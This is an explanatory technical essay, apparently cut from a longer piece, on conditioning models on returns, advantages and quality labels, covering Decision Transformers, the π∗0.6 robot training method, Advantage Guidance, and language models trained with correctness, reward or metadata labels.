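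When the requested return is higher than any in the training data, the result depends on how the network generalises. Such requests are common. For Qbert and Seaquest, Chen and colleagues asked for about five times the highest return in the dataset. They report that requests above the dataset's maximum still worked in Seaquest, and take this as evidence that the model can sometimes extrapolate. However, the model scored only 2.5 in Seaquest on a scale where a professional gets 100, so exceeding the best return in the dataset did not require much skill.

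Extrapolation may also have contributed to the worst result in Emmons and colleagues' tables. In a simulated kitchen, a robot arm has to complete several jobs, such as opening a microwave and flipping a switch. Plain cloning of human demonstrations scored 51.5 out of 100, while the return-conditioned network, with a requested return of 110, scored 1.0. Emmons and colleagues do not isolate the cause, and the high request is only one possibility. Still, the comparison shows that a network conditioned on a high return can perform far worse than plain imitation.

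### Letting the model propose the request

The user of an ordinary Decision Transformer has to pick the target return, as *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) notes. This is awkward when one model plays dozens of games with different scoring. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) removed the choice by having the model predict the return. They trained one network on 4.1 billion steps from 41 Atari games, recorded across every stage of another agent's learning. Their sequences place the game screen before the return, so the model can estimate from the screen how likely each return is.

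Sampling from that estimate would reproduce the mixed quality of the archive. Lee and colleagues therefore tilt it towards high returns, with a method they adapted from controlled text generation:

P(R | expert) ∝ P(R) × exp(κ × (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low))

Here P(R) is the model's prediction, R_low and R_high are −20 and 100, and κ, which sets the strength of the tilt, is 10. The program samples a return from the tilted distribution, and the model then samples an action given that return. The program repeats both steps at every timestep, so it does not need to subtract rewards from an initial requested return.

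With these settings, each extra 12 points of return multiplies the weight by *e*, about 2.7. Suppose the model gives a 90% chance to a return of 10 and a 10% chance to a return of 70. The weight of the higher return grows by a factor of about 148 relative to the lower one, and its probability rises to 94%. A return of 100 with an original chance of one in a million rises only to about one in 9,000. The requested return therefore stays high but within the range that is plausible under the model. A fixed request of five times the maximum does not guarantee this.

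Combining the two sampling steps gives another version of the reweighting formula, in which each action's recorded probability is multiplied by the average of the exponential factor over the returns that followed it. For the same mean return, this average is higher when the return depends on luck. An action that leads to 0 or 100 with equal chance gets about 32 times the factor of one that always leads to 50. Atari games are nearly deterministic, and Lee and colleagues also switched off the option that randomly repeats the player's actions, so their results provide little evidence about how the method handles luck.

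Their largest model reached 126% of human performance on an average that leaves out the best and worst quarters of the games, while the training data scored 101% on the same measure. They report that it beat a behaviour-cloning model of the same size in 31 of the 41 games, though in their table of raw average scores it is ahead in 35, some by very little. The difference between the two models varied widely by game. The larger changes included a rise from about 5,200 to 14,700 in Asterix and a fall from 63 to 5 in Bank Heist, while the score in Freeway barely moved. They trained each large model only once.

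Lee and colleagues repeated the filtering test at this larger scale, with a smaller version of the network. Cloning improved when they kept only the best 10% of runs in each game, but the Decision Transformer did better with all the data than with the best 10%, and it beat the filtered clone. This is the best evidence here that conditioning can do more than filter. Even 10% of this archive is about 400 million steps, so a shortage of data is less likely to explain the result than in the original Atari test. A network can still learn from poor runs what the games look like and what bad decisions lead to, and the return label lets it do so without imitating them.

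In a small experiment, Chen and colleagues found a possible further advantage. They trained a model on random walks through a network of 20 points, then had it find the shortest route to a goal using a similar tilt towards high returns. Its routes were close to the shortest possible, and 15.8% of them did not appear as a continuous stretch in the training data. The model had joined pieces of different walks, which is called stitching and which return conditioning is not generally guaranteed to achieve.

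### What matters in practice

Emmons and colleagues tested which parts of these systems are essential. Their network has two hidden layers, no transformer and no memory of earlier steps. It receives the situation and either the average reward still to come or a goal situation for the agent to reach. On the running tasks, including datasets of purely random behaviour, the return version averaged 54.7, close to the Decision Transformer's 57.0 and filtered cloning's 56.2. Return conditioning therefore does not require a transformer, at least when the situation token contains everything relevant.

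The choice of what to condition on had a much larger effect. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to walk to a particular place in a maze, and the archive mixes successful and failed runs. Conditioning on return scored 25.6, below the 41.4 from cloning successful runs. Conditioning on the location of the goal scored 53.5. In the kitchen, the goal version scored 54.0 and the return version 1.0. A goal states what to do, while a return states only how well it should turn out. (By analogy, a prompt that describes the desired answer may help more than one that asks for a good answer.)

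The goal-conditioned version relies on extra information, because the experimenter has to know what the reward is for. It also did not beat plain behavioural cloning by much on the kitchen tasks, where cloning already did well.

Network size also affected performance. A conditioned network has to represent good, mediocre and bad policies, so it needs more capacity than a network that imitates one policy. But a larger network can memorise a small dataset. Emmons and colleagues found that dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Prediction error on held-out data was not a reliable indicator of return. On the kitchen tasks, settings with nearly identical errors differed in return by a factor of up to 1.4.

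They also tuned the requested return separately for each task, as Chen and colleagues had done. This requires trying the model in the environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. Chen and colleagues raised the same objection to filtered cloning, where someone has to choose the share of runs to keep. Published scores for both methods therefore depend on some trial and error that a real user might not be able to do.

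### Where the method stands now

The experiments by Chen, Emmons, Lee and their colleagues date from 2021 and 2022. Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) published the most systematic later comparison in *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* They found that whether Decision Transformers were preferable depended mostly on the rewards and on who produced the data.

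With rewards at every step, CQL scored 83.6 on D4RL and the Decision Transformer scored 77.5. Moving each run's whole reward to its last step, while leaving every situation and action unchanged, reduced CQL's score to 40.8, but the Decision Transformer still scored 76.6. Adding lower-return runs never reduced the Decision Transformer's performance, but it sometimes reduced CQL's. CQL was more robust to the combination of low-quality data and strong random disturbances, as the luck problem would suggest.

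On simulated robot-arm tasks from the Robomimic collection, the Decision Transformer succeeded 88% of the time when trained on machine-generated runs with a reward only at the end, against 57% for plain cloning. On demonstrations by people of mixed proficiency, cloning did better, succeeding 80% of the time against 72%. Bhargava and colleagues suspect that the human datasets were good enough to imitate and too small for a sequence model. A simpler reason may also be that the reward for completing a task was fixed, so skilled and clumsy demonstrators who finished had the same return, and conditioning on it could do little to select the more skilled demonstrations.

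Bhargava and colleagues also cloned only the best runs in one experiment, where keeping the top 20% to 40% worked best, but they did not include filtering in their main comparison. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) did in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*. They kept the top 10% of runs in D4RL, or the successful runs in Robomimic, and cloned them with a network that had half as many parameters as the Decision Transformer and trained in a third of the time. Filtering beat the Decision Transformer on seven of the nine D4RL datasets, with an average score of 78.2 against 75.4, and on both Robomimic tasks. They argue that when the only reward comes at the end, a return label just marks which runs are good, so a filter should serve the same purpose.

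The margins are small. One dataset, Hopper medium-replay, accounts for most of the D4RL lead, and without it the average gap is under half a point. I would call this a tie in performance, which still favours the method that needs less compute. Omori and colleagues tested only tasks with the reward at the end and based their doubts about other tasks on earlier papers. They also trained a Decision Transformer on the filtered runs alone. It did slightly worse than the version trained on all the runs on D4RL and slightly better on Robomimic, so these results don't reliably show the benefit of keeping poor runs that was clear across Lee and colleagues' many games.

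By 2026, the plain Decision Transformer served mostly as a starting point for other designs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still devotes a chapter to the family and compares the desired return to a prompt. But Yang and Zhang's version needs a learned value function, which the original did without. In *DT-JEPA*, Ni, Ni and colleagues (2026) drop the return because very different futures can have the same total reward. Their model predicts a compressed description of what is likely to happen next and conditions its actions on that. It can therefore train on recordings without rewards, and a value function then adapts it to a particular task. They report better D4RL results than earlier Decision Transformers and other offline methods.

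### What carries over to language

Unlike most prompt experiments, these experiments can establish cause and effect, because the return is a known number, the simulator can restart from the same situation, and the experimenter can change only the requested return. The results on Key-to-Door and the 41 Atari games leave little doubt that a sequence model trained on behaviour of mixed quality can select the better behaviour when an explicit score identifies it.

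However, the conditions were unusually helpful. Every training sequence carried a correct score, and the model received an updated request before each action. A persona prompt, by contrast, appears once at the top and is not revised as the answer goes well or badly. Chen and colleagues drew a similar contrast with earlier work on controlled text generation, which mostly used constant labels. The tasks were also mostly predictable. Paster and colleagues note that offline methods had mainly been tested on deterministic or nearly deterministic tasks, such as running and Atari.

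In the result closest to ordinary prompting, a cloned model given recent moves but no return beat a model given the return but no earlier moves. If the cloned model was inferring the skill of the player it was imitating, a weak player's opening should make its later moves weaker, even from an equally good position, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

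## Robot policies told which actions were better than average

A return label scores each action in a run by everything that happens afterwards. Suppose a robot picks up a shirt perfectly in the first minute and drops it in the fourth. The run fails, so the perfect grasp is labelled a failure in the training data, while a clumsy grasp in a run that succeeds by luck is labelled a success. A run of several minutes contains thousands of small movements, and its return carries little information about any one of them.

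Later work therefore often replaced the return with the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the average return from situation *s* under the behaviour policy, and Q(s, a) is the average return after taking action *a* there and then following the same policy. In the lottery with a guaranteed payment of 0.9, the recorded player averaged 0.5. The payment therefore has an advantage of +0.4, and the ticket, worth 0.1 on average, has an advantage of −0.4. Even a winning ticket is labelled −0.4, so a model prompted with a high advantage takes the payment. This method requires estimating the averages, usually by training a second network called a *value function*.

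Kumar and colleagues had tried both kinds of label in 2019. Zhou and Levine (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, tested modern versions of both on 26 simulated robot-arm tasks. On average, policies conditioned on return succeeded about 11% of the time, and those conditioned on advantage about 49%. The return label was an estimated average rather than the actual result of the run, so luck had little effect on either label. The gap probably comes from subtracting V(s). A high return mainly marks situations close to the goal, and a robot that has just started may have no action that matches a request for one.

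### How π∗0.6 uses the advantage

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) applied advantage conditioning to real robots at Physical Intelligence, a robotics company. Its model, also called π∗0.6, is a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. It combines Gemma 3, an open Google model that reads text and images, with a smaller network that turns random noise into movements in small steps. This method, called flow matching, closely resembles the diffusion used in image generators.

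The training procedure, RECAP, works as follows.

1. The robot attempts the task, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. An operator can take over during an attempt to correct a mistake.
2. A value function learns to predict how each recorded run will end. Every step costs 1 point and a failure costs a large extra amount, so in a run that is going well the predicted value is roughly minus the number of steps left.
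3. The program computes an advantage for each action from the value function's predictions before it and 50 steps after it. If the value function expected 1,000 more steps and 50 steps later expects only 900, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = +50, because the robot is 50 steps ahead of expectations.
4. The program compares the advantage with a threshold and writes "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" into the model's input, after the instruction and before the action.
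5. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with these labels.
6. At run time the program always writes "Advantage: positive".

The new attempts then go into the dataset, and the cycle can repeat. Before the first cycle, Amin and colleagues trained the model with the same kind of label on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots and tasks.

With *s* now including the instruction, the policy minimises the average over all recorded actions of

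−log π(a | s) − α × log π(a | s, I)

where *I* is "positive" if A(s, a) > ε and "negative" otherwise. The first term is plain imitation and the second is imitation given the label, with α setting the balance between them. In practice, Amin and colleagues simply left the label out of 30% of the training examples, which teaches one network to act both with and without it.

The company chose the threshold ε for each task, so "positive" does not quite mean better than average. It usually set ε so that about 40% of the robot's own attempts counted as positive. For folding T-shirts, where the first policy was reliable but slow, only 10% counted, so the label mostly marked fast work. An operator's corrections always counted as positive, whatever the value function predicted.

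The labels also still depend partly on luck. A fine-tuning label includes whatever happened in the 50 steps after the action. During the initial training on demonstrations, the program used the result of the whole run minus the predicted value, so a grasp could get a bad label because of a later accident. Amin and colleagues accepted this noisier estimate because it took little compute and worked well on a large, varied dataset.

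If 40% of the behaviour in a situation is labelled positive, the reweighting formula implies that conditioning an exactly learned policy on "positive" multiplies the probability of those actions by 2.5 and sets the rest to zero. Cloning only the positive actions would give the same policy, so any benefit from also training on the negative ones has to come from generalisation, as with the filtered clones in the Decision Transformer experiments.

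### The company's results

Amin and colleagues tested the method on a pair of six-jointed arms that folded laundry, made double espressos on a commercial machine and assembled cardboard boxes for a factory. Each task had a time limit, from 200 seconds for a T-shirt or an espresso to 600 for a box. They measured the success rate and *throughput*, the number of successes per hour.

The main baseline was the same model fine-tuned on human demonstrations, before it learned from its own attempts. Training on those attempts more than doubled throughput on espresso and on the hardest laundry item, a button-up shirt, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry. In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the baseline often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human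 corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

These gains come from the whole procedure, which adds data, human corrections and further training as well as a label. The T-shirt and shorts task better isolates the effect of the robot's own practice, because the company used no corrections there. Two rounds of 300 attempts still raised throughput by 50%.

The best evidence that the label itself helps comes from a comparison of training methods on that task. Amin and colleagues trained a policy on the same robot data with advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which gives high-advantage actions more weight in training but adds no label. They also tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that changes action probabilities directly. Both had much lower throughput than RECAP, although AWR's success rate was reasonable. The difference may not come entirely from the label, since the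 AWR policy started from a version of the model that had not been trained with advantage labels. None of the main comparisons runs the finished model with "Advantage: negative", which would show directly how much the label changes its behaviour.

The company also measured its own system, and outsiders have had limited means to check the results. *RePO-VLA* (2026) reports that the official code and trained models were unavailable when it was submitted, so its comparison used another group's reproduction, without the online practice loop. It does not claim that either method is better overall. *Learning to Fold* (2026) describes a robotics competition entry that used RECAP-style labels together with AWR and placed first online and second offline. The entrant called his choice of methods "a subjective bet", and because he combined them, the result can't show what the labels contributed.

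### Amplifying the effect of a label

A model that can act both with and without a label can also use *classifier-free guidance*, a method from image generation. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), by Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans, trained one network to generate images both with a class label, such as "dog", and with an empty one. The difference between the two predictions points towards images that fit the label better, and guidance multiplies that difference by a weight *w*.

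A diffusion model in effect learns the *score*, the direction in which a small change to the output raises its log-probability fastest. For actions, the guided score is

score(a | s) + w × [score(a | s, positive) − score(a | s)]

This corresponds to sampling actions with probability proportional to

β(a | s) × [π(a | s, positive) / β(a | s)]^w

where β is again the behaviour policy. A weight of 0 gives plain imitation and a weight of 1 gives ordinary conditioning. Above 1, the policy goes further in the direction of the label than any labelled data did.

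In the chess position, when the label is a win, each unit of *w* doubles the odds of the knight sacrifice. A weight of 10 therefore has the same effect as ten rounds of success conditioning with fixed winning rates, but without retraining.

Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, connected diffusion guidance to reinforcement learning. If better actions are always more likely to have the label and learning is exact, guidance towards the label can't make the policy worse than the recorded behaviour. Frans and colleagues found that performance in offline tasks reliably rose with the guidance weight. The method also works with labels other than advantage. For example, it can amplify the effect of a goal in a policy that imitates goal-directed behaviour, without a value function.

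Real networks limit how far this can go. Amin and colleagues found that high weights pushed π∗0.6 to the edge of the movements it had learned and could make it too aggressive. They mostly used a weight of 1, with moderate weights of 1.5 to 2.5 where these helped, and relied on a stricter threshold to select better actions during training. (In theory, a perfectly clean yes-or-no label leaves guidance nothing to amplify above weight 1, because the bad actions already have probability zero. Noise in the labels and imperfect learning are what give the higher weights an effect.)

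### Policies that ignore the advantage

Guidance amplifies the difference a label makes, so it can do little if the label makes almost no difference, which Zhou and Levine found is often the case. Their finding is more credible because they both co-wrote the π∗0.6 paper and Levine was an author of the 2019 method they criticise.

They trained a policy in the style of Kumar and colleagues, with the advantage given as a number instead of a two-way label, and tested it on 20 simulated tasks such as moving cubes and solving a button puzzle. They requested different advantages and used the value function to score the resulting actions. The achieved advantage barely rose with the request, especially on long tasks, and requests for a high advantage often produced actions whose advantage was much lower. Changing the request also had essentially no effect on the success rate.

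Zhou and Levine also tested how the advantages affected training. They computed the *gradient*, the direction in which training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error, once with the true advantages and once with random numbers in their place. The cosine similarity between the two gradients was close to 1, which means they pointed in nearly the same direction. The true advantages were therefore training the policy in nearly the same way as random numbers would have.

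The policy generates each action from random noise. Raising the requested advantage from the 10th to the 90th percentile for a situation, with the noise held fixed, changed the action less than half as much as drawing new noise did.

They propose that this happens because, in a continuous world, the dataset usually contains only one recorded action for any exact situation. The network can predict that action fairly well from the situation alone, so using the advantage hardly reduces its error. The data also rarely includes two actions of different quality from the same situation, so it provides little direct evidence of how a higher advantage should change the action.

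Multiplying the advantage into every layer, as in the 2019 design, did not prevent this. Replacing the network with a transformer more than twice as large made the actions vary more with the request, but the gradients still hardly depended on the labels and the success rate did not improve.

Zhou and Levine's method, Advantage Guidance, trains two networks. The first learns plain imitation, and the second then learns only the correction to add for a given advantage, so it can't reduce the error just by repeating what the first already does. For each situation, the imitation policy also generates seven extra actions, and the value function scores them alongside the recorded one. Training the second network on all eight supplies the missing comparison between actions in the same situation, but it requires a value function that can evaluate actions nobody took.

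Their third change is to the guidance. Ordinary guidance towards an advantage of 2 favours actions close to 2 and penalises anything better. If the labels have Gaussian noise with variance σ², the penalty on the log-probability is w × (2 − A)² / 2σ². Zhou and Levine instead use the difference between a high request *y₊* and a low one *y₋*. The squared terms cancel, and each action's recorded probability is multiplied by

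exp(w × (y₊ − y₋) × A / σ²)

up to a constant. This always increases with the advantage, much like the exponential tilt towards high returns in the multi-game Decision Transformer.

The table gives average success rates in per cent. "Positive only" clones the actions with positive advantage, and "Guidance" is the method of Frans and colleagues. EDP is a conventional method that adjusts the policy directly towards actions to which the value function assigns high values. The last row averages six tasks with data from near-expert demonstrations. Each of the other rows averages five tasks with data from a scripted robot pursuing random goals.

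| Tasks | Return | Advantage | Positive only | Guidance | EDP | Advantage Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cube | 27.5 | 91.8 | 75.7 | 84.9 | 99.0 | 94.9 |
| Two cubes | 1.7 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| Mixed scene | 20.5 | 91.5 | 89.9 | 92.9 | 73.8 | 86.0 |
| Button puzzle | 1.9 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 63.8 | 79.3 |
| Demonstrations | 5.8 | 56.0 | 55.3 | 69.4 | 68.6 | 83.1 |

The naive advantage-conditioned policy made little use of its label, most clearly on the button puzzle. All the methods used the same value function, which contained enough information for 79.3% success on the puzzle, but this policy achieved 2.9%. Overall, it did only slightly better than cloning the positive actions, so it gained little from the extra data and the finer label.

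Ordinary guidance added 14 points over positive-only cloning on the demonstration tasks and little elsewhere. The two methods have identical results on every puzzle task, down to the error bars, which may be a copying mistake. Advantage Guidance did worse than the naive policy on one task in the mixed scene, succeeding 38% of the time compared with about 80%.

In a separate comparison, both changes to the training made the policy respond more to the advantage and raised its success rate. Once the policy responded properly to the advantage, requesting a high one worked about as well as Advantage Guidance on the 20 scripted tasks. On the demonstration tasks, performance fell sharply when the requested advantage exceeded what the narrow data covered, and Advantage Guidance did much better. Zhou and Levine also tried sampling several actions from a plain imitation policy and keeping the one the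 value function rated highest. With enough samples, this slightly beat Advantage Guidance on the scripted tasks, but it used far more computation and did worse on the demonstration tasks.

### Where the label enters the network

Zhou and Levine's experiments were all in simulation with small networks, whereas π∗0.6 uses a large network with a written label. In *ALIGN*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied written labels on real robots. They trained policies to stack bowls and hang a key. For each task, they used 100 clean demonstrations and 100 with deliberate mistakes and recoveries. They ran every policy 30 times.

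Plain imitation of all the data succeeded in 15 of 30 trials with the bowls and 1 of 30 with the key. A π∗0.6-style policy, with thresholded scores and a label in the prompt, succeeded in 15 with the bowls and 8 with the key. This is one of the few outside tests of the approach, and the approach helped with the key but not the bowls. The test used far less data than Physical Intelligence did and had no repeated practice, so it doesn't contradict the company's results.

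Wang and colleagues argue that such a policy can lose the signal in two places. The first is the label. It comes from subtracting two imperfect value estimates, which increases the error, and near the threshold a small error flips the label. They instead trained a classifier to predict "positive" or "negative" directly from two moments in a run. They trained it on clean demonstrations, counting a pair as positive if the second moment came more than 30 frames after the first. On hand-labelled runs, the classifier found 79% of the useful moments in the bowl task, compared with 71% for the π∗0.6-style labels, at about the same precision. With the classifier's labels in the prompt, the policy succeeded in 21 trials with the bowls and 12 with the key.

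The second place is the label's route into the network. A label in the prompt passes through the language part of the model before it reaches the part that generates movements. Wang and colleagues instead fed the label directly into the movement part, where it rescaled the internal values at every layer. With the same labels, successes in 30 trials rose from 21 to 27 for the bowls and from 12 to 17 for the key. Changing only the label also changed the predicted movements more consistently than it did when the label was in the prompt. Gains this small in the number of successes are suggestive at best, and Wang and colleagues say their results do not establish that the two improvements help independently.

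The prompt's weak effect may not be limited to quality labels. In another test, Wang and colleagues trained one policy on three tasks, with a written instruction for each. With the instruction alone, the policy never unscrewed a bottle cap and stacked bowls in 27% of trials. When they also fed the task's identity directly into the movement network, it unscrewed the cap in 73% of trials and stacked the bowls in 80%.

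A model may therefore not use a label in its training data, even if the label is accurate. Training the model to predict recorded actions rewards it for using the label only to the extent that the label improves the predictions, and the robot's situation may already be enough to predict the action.

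## Language models trained with quality labels

Text is often harder to predict from its context than a robot's action is from its situation. A programming problem, for example, has many possible solutions, some right and some wrong, so labelling each solution as right or wrong can help a model predict it. Training on labelled text is the closest counterpart of return conditioning in language models, because the experimenter knows each label and can change it in the prompt. The two most important comparisons are whether requesting high quality in the prompt works better than omitting the label, and whether keeping labelled bad text in the training data works better than deleting it.

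### Correct and incorrect programs

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind system that wrote programs for online coding contests. AlphaCode's final training set held 13,328 problems with an average of about 920 human submissions each, and about 36% of the submissions were correct. The developers put the line "CORRECT SOLUTION" or "INCORRECT SOLUTION" at the top of each problem description, depending on whether the submission the model had to predict was correct. When AlphaCode attempted a new problem, the line always read "CORRECT SOLUTION".

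During training, a small extra network learned to classify submissions as correct or incorrect. Li and colleagues seem to have added this classifier and the label together in one step of their ablation, an experiment that adds components step by step. For each problem, their billion-parameter model wrote many programs. The system discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement and submitted at most 10 of the rest. The table gives the share of validation problems solved, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

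| Programs written per problem | Without label and classifier | With both |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.8% (6.4–7.0) | 10.6% (9.8–11.1) |
| 10,000 | 13.7% (12.8–14.9) | 16.6% (16.4–16.9) |
| 100,000 | 19.3% (18.1–20.0) | 20.2% (19.6–20.7) |
| 1,000,000 | 22.4% (21.3–23.0) | 23.2% (21.7–23.9) |

The improvement is clear for the two smaller sample sizes, while the intervals overlap for the larger ones. Without the label, going from 1,000 to 10,000 programs added 6.9 points, so the 3.8 points gained at 1,000 were worth roughly as much as writing three and a half times as many programs. That is a plausible size for the effect. In the reweighting formula, conditioning on a label that fits 36% of the data can multiply the probability of any program by at most 1/0.36, or about 2.8. (The comparison is loose, because the share of correct submissions varies between problems and the classifier may have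 contributed.)

Li and colleagues also changed the line at test time, which isolates the effect of the request. With "INCORRECT SOLUTION" at the top, the model solved fewer problems under the limit of 10 submissions, but not when it could submit everything it wrote. They suggest that it wrote more programs that passed the example tests but failed the hidden ones, as many wrong human submissions do. Leaving the line out reduced the solve rate slightly on both measures, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model had presumably seen one of the two lines in every training example, so a description with neither was unfamiliar, which should have made the drop larger. The gain in the table may therefore come more from what the model learned from the labels than from the request for a correct solution.

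The ablation does not settle whether labelling incorrect submissions works better than deleting them, because its description doesn't specify whether the models without labels also trained on those submissions. The result favours labelling over deletion if those models trained only on correct submissions, and otherwise favours labelling over mixing the incorrect ones in unmarked.

Fewer than 1% of the programs from AlphaCode's models passed even the example tests, whereas a model that had learned the label perfectly would write only correct programs when prompted for them. Conditioning can favour correct programs only as far as the model can predict, while writing a program, whether it will be correct. This is difficult in contest problems, where a correct program may differ from an incorrect one by a single character.

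AlphaCode's descriptions also included tags for the type of algorithm, which could change the output a lot. On one problem about prime numbers, the tag "number theory" led to 29 correct programs and "brute force" to 9, from about 2,000 attempts each. This resembles the result of Emmons and colleagues, whose policies did better when conditioned on a goal than on a return. But across the validation set, the true tags did no better than random tags that changed with every attempt (13.3% against 13.5% with 1,024 programs), because the random tags made the model try more approaches.

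### Reward tokens in a training loop

AlphaCode's labels came with a fixed archive of human work. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) instead trains a model on its own labelled output, as a replacement for ordinary reinforcement learning. The method starts with a pretrained model and a program that scores text, then repeats three steps.

1. The model continues a large set of prompts, and the scored continuations go into a pool.
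2. The program sorts the pool by score, divides it into equal groups and gives each group its own reward token.
3. The model trains to predict each continuation from its prompt and reward token, drawing equally from all the groups.

After the first round, the model writes its continuations with the token for the best group in front of the prompt, and users do the same with the finished model. Training maximises the average of

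log p(y | x, r) − β × Σ KL(p₀ ‖ p)

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the continuation, *r* its reward token, *p* the model and *p₀* the original model. The KL divergence measures how far the model's prediction for each token has moved from the original, and the sum runs over the tokens of the continuation. With β at 0.05, this term discourages the model from giving up fluent English to get a better score.

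Lu and colleagues used Quark to make GPT-2 less toxic. They generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless test prompts and counted how often at least one was toxic. This happened for 52.0% of prompts with the original model, 4.4% after training with PPO and 3.5% after Quark. On creative writing prompts, which were not part of the training, the rates were 61.0%, 4.8% and 1.8%. Quark's text was also a little more fluent than PPO's. The same commercial classifier supplied the training scores and judged the results, which could make both methods look better than they are, but human raters also judged Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of pairs and more toxic in only 7%.

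At any point in training, toxicity rose steadily from the best reward token to the worst. Toxicity also fell over time for every token, including the worst, because a token marks a rank within the pool and the pool improved.

Lu and colleagues tested the effect of deleting the other groups by training on the best group alone, once with its token and once without. These figures come from their validation prompts. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger GPT-2 model predicts the text, so lower is more fluent. The last column is the number of different three-word sequences relative to the length of the text.

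| Training data | At least one toxic continuation | Perplexity | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| All groups, with tokens | 3.5% | 12.7 | 0.83 |
| Best group only, with its token | 1.4% | 21.9 | 0.66 |
| Best group only, no token | 14.6% | 14.2 | 0.77 |

Training on the best group with its token gave the least toxic text, but the text was much less fluent and more repetitive. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to a small set of examples. Without tokens, the filtered model was four times as likely as the labelled one to write something toxic, which seems to favour labelling. However, as described, the two filtered runs differ only in a constant token, which carries no information about quality. Lu and colleagues don't explain in their discussion why it made a tenfold difference, so the comparison between labelling and deleting is harder to interpret than it appears from the table.

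Another of their experiments compared the effects of the token and the prompt. They trained a model to write positive text, then put the best token before different prompts. After neutral prompts, 95% of the continuations were positive. After prompts chosen because GPT-2 always continued them negatively, 47% were. The token had a large effect in both cases, but the prompt mattered about as much.

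### Labels from the start of pretraining

In AlphaCode and Quark, the labels came after the model had learned from a large amount of unlabelled text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) added them from the beginning in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained small models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. Before almost every sentence or line of code, they put one of two special tokens, for good or bad, chosen by an automatic scorer. To generate text, they prompted the model with the good token and blocked it from producing the bad one.

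They ran the experiment separately for three kinds of unwanted text: toxic language, personal details such as e-mail addresses, and code that breaks Python's style guide. The average toxicity score of the model's output, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with labels. As with Quark, the classifier that labelled the training text also graded the output.

For comparison, Korbak and colleagues deleted the documents with the worst average scores and repeated the remaining ones until the model had trained on the same number of tokens. Deletion was the best or second-best method for avoiding unwanted text on all three tasks, and it beat labelling on code style.

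The argument for labelling bad text instead of deleting it was that the model could still learn from it. Deletion harmed the model more than any other method on two of the three tasks, as measured by how well it predicted text written by GPT-3, then a much stronger model. The evidence from ordinary benchmarks is weaker. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the labelled models averaged 71.4 after further training in one comparison and 72.5 in the other, against 71.0 and 71.4 for the models trained without the bad text. Repeated runs varied by 0.5 to 0.9 points, so the first gap is within that variation and the second only slightly exceeds it. On a test of writing working Python programs, deletion did as well as or better than labelling, and only deletion matched ordinary pretraining when the model had 100 attempts per problem.

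Korbak and colleagues always sampled with the good token, so their experiment can't separate the effect of requesting good text from the effect of training with labels. It does show that labelling sentences worked much better than labelling whole documents, much as an advantage for each action is more informative to a robot than a return for the whole run. Using labels from the start of training also helped. The score for personal details was 0.0013 for a model that had labels throughout, compared with 0.0018 for one that had them only in the second half. Korbak and colleagues note that Google later got good results on toxicity with PaLM 2 by labelling only a fraction of the pretraining data.

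In a further test, another language model spent ten rounds writing prompts designed to provoke bad output. The labelled model received the good token followed by each prompt. Its scores for toxicity and personal details stayed up to ten times lower than the ordinary model's, but they kept rising from round to round with no sign of levelling off. One of the most effective prompts was a row of made-up e-mail addresses, which led the labelled model to produce roughly one personal detail for every 17 characters. After a list of addresses, the most likely next item is another address, and the good token earlier in the sequence doesn't outweigh that.

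### Naming the source

Most web pages have no quality score, but their addresses are known. A label for the source could partly replace a quality score, since some sites are more reliable than others. Allen-Zhu and Li tested an artificial version of this in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), using synthetic data that let them measure how much knowledge a model had stored. In one setting, adding junk data to the training set reduced the useful knowledge stored by a factor of 20. With a special token in front of all the useful text, the junk data reduced it by a factor of 2.

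They compare the token to adding wikipedia.org to the start of every Wikipedia paragraph. The token doesn't state that the text is good, so the model has to learn during training that text marked this way is worth learning from. Repeating the useful facts more often also helped, even without the token. The factor fell to 3 after 300 exposures to each fact and to 1.3 after 1,000, compared with a model that had seen each fact 100 times without any junk. The experiment measures how much a model stores from a mixed training set, not whether a user can ask the finished model for better answers.

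In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao and colleagues put the web address before each document during pretraining, then removed the addresses at the end of training so that the model could also work without them. This sped up pretraining by as much as 33%. Adding suitable metadata to the prompt further improved performance on downstream tasks and reduced harmful output.

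Gao and colleagues' result is better evidence than AlphaCode's test that requesting quality in the prompt helps, because their model had trained both with and without the label, so both kinds of prompt were familiar. The training of π∗0.6 also mixed labelled and unlabelled examples. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, although they estimate that results vary little between runs, and they did not study what happens after post-training.

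As its title suggests, Fan and colleagues' *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) distinguishes labels that help a model learn from labels that guide what it writes. A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (2025), sharpens the distinction by placing the label either before or after the document. A label placed afterwards can't serve as a request, because the model has already written the text, but the model still has to learn what kind of document it has read to predict the label. AlphaCode's extra classifier worked on the same principle.

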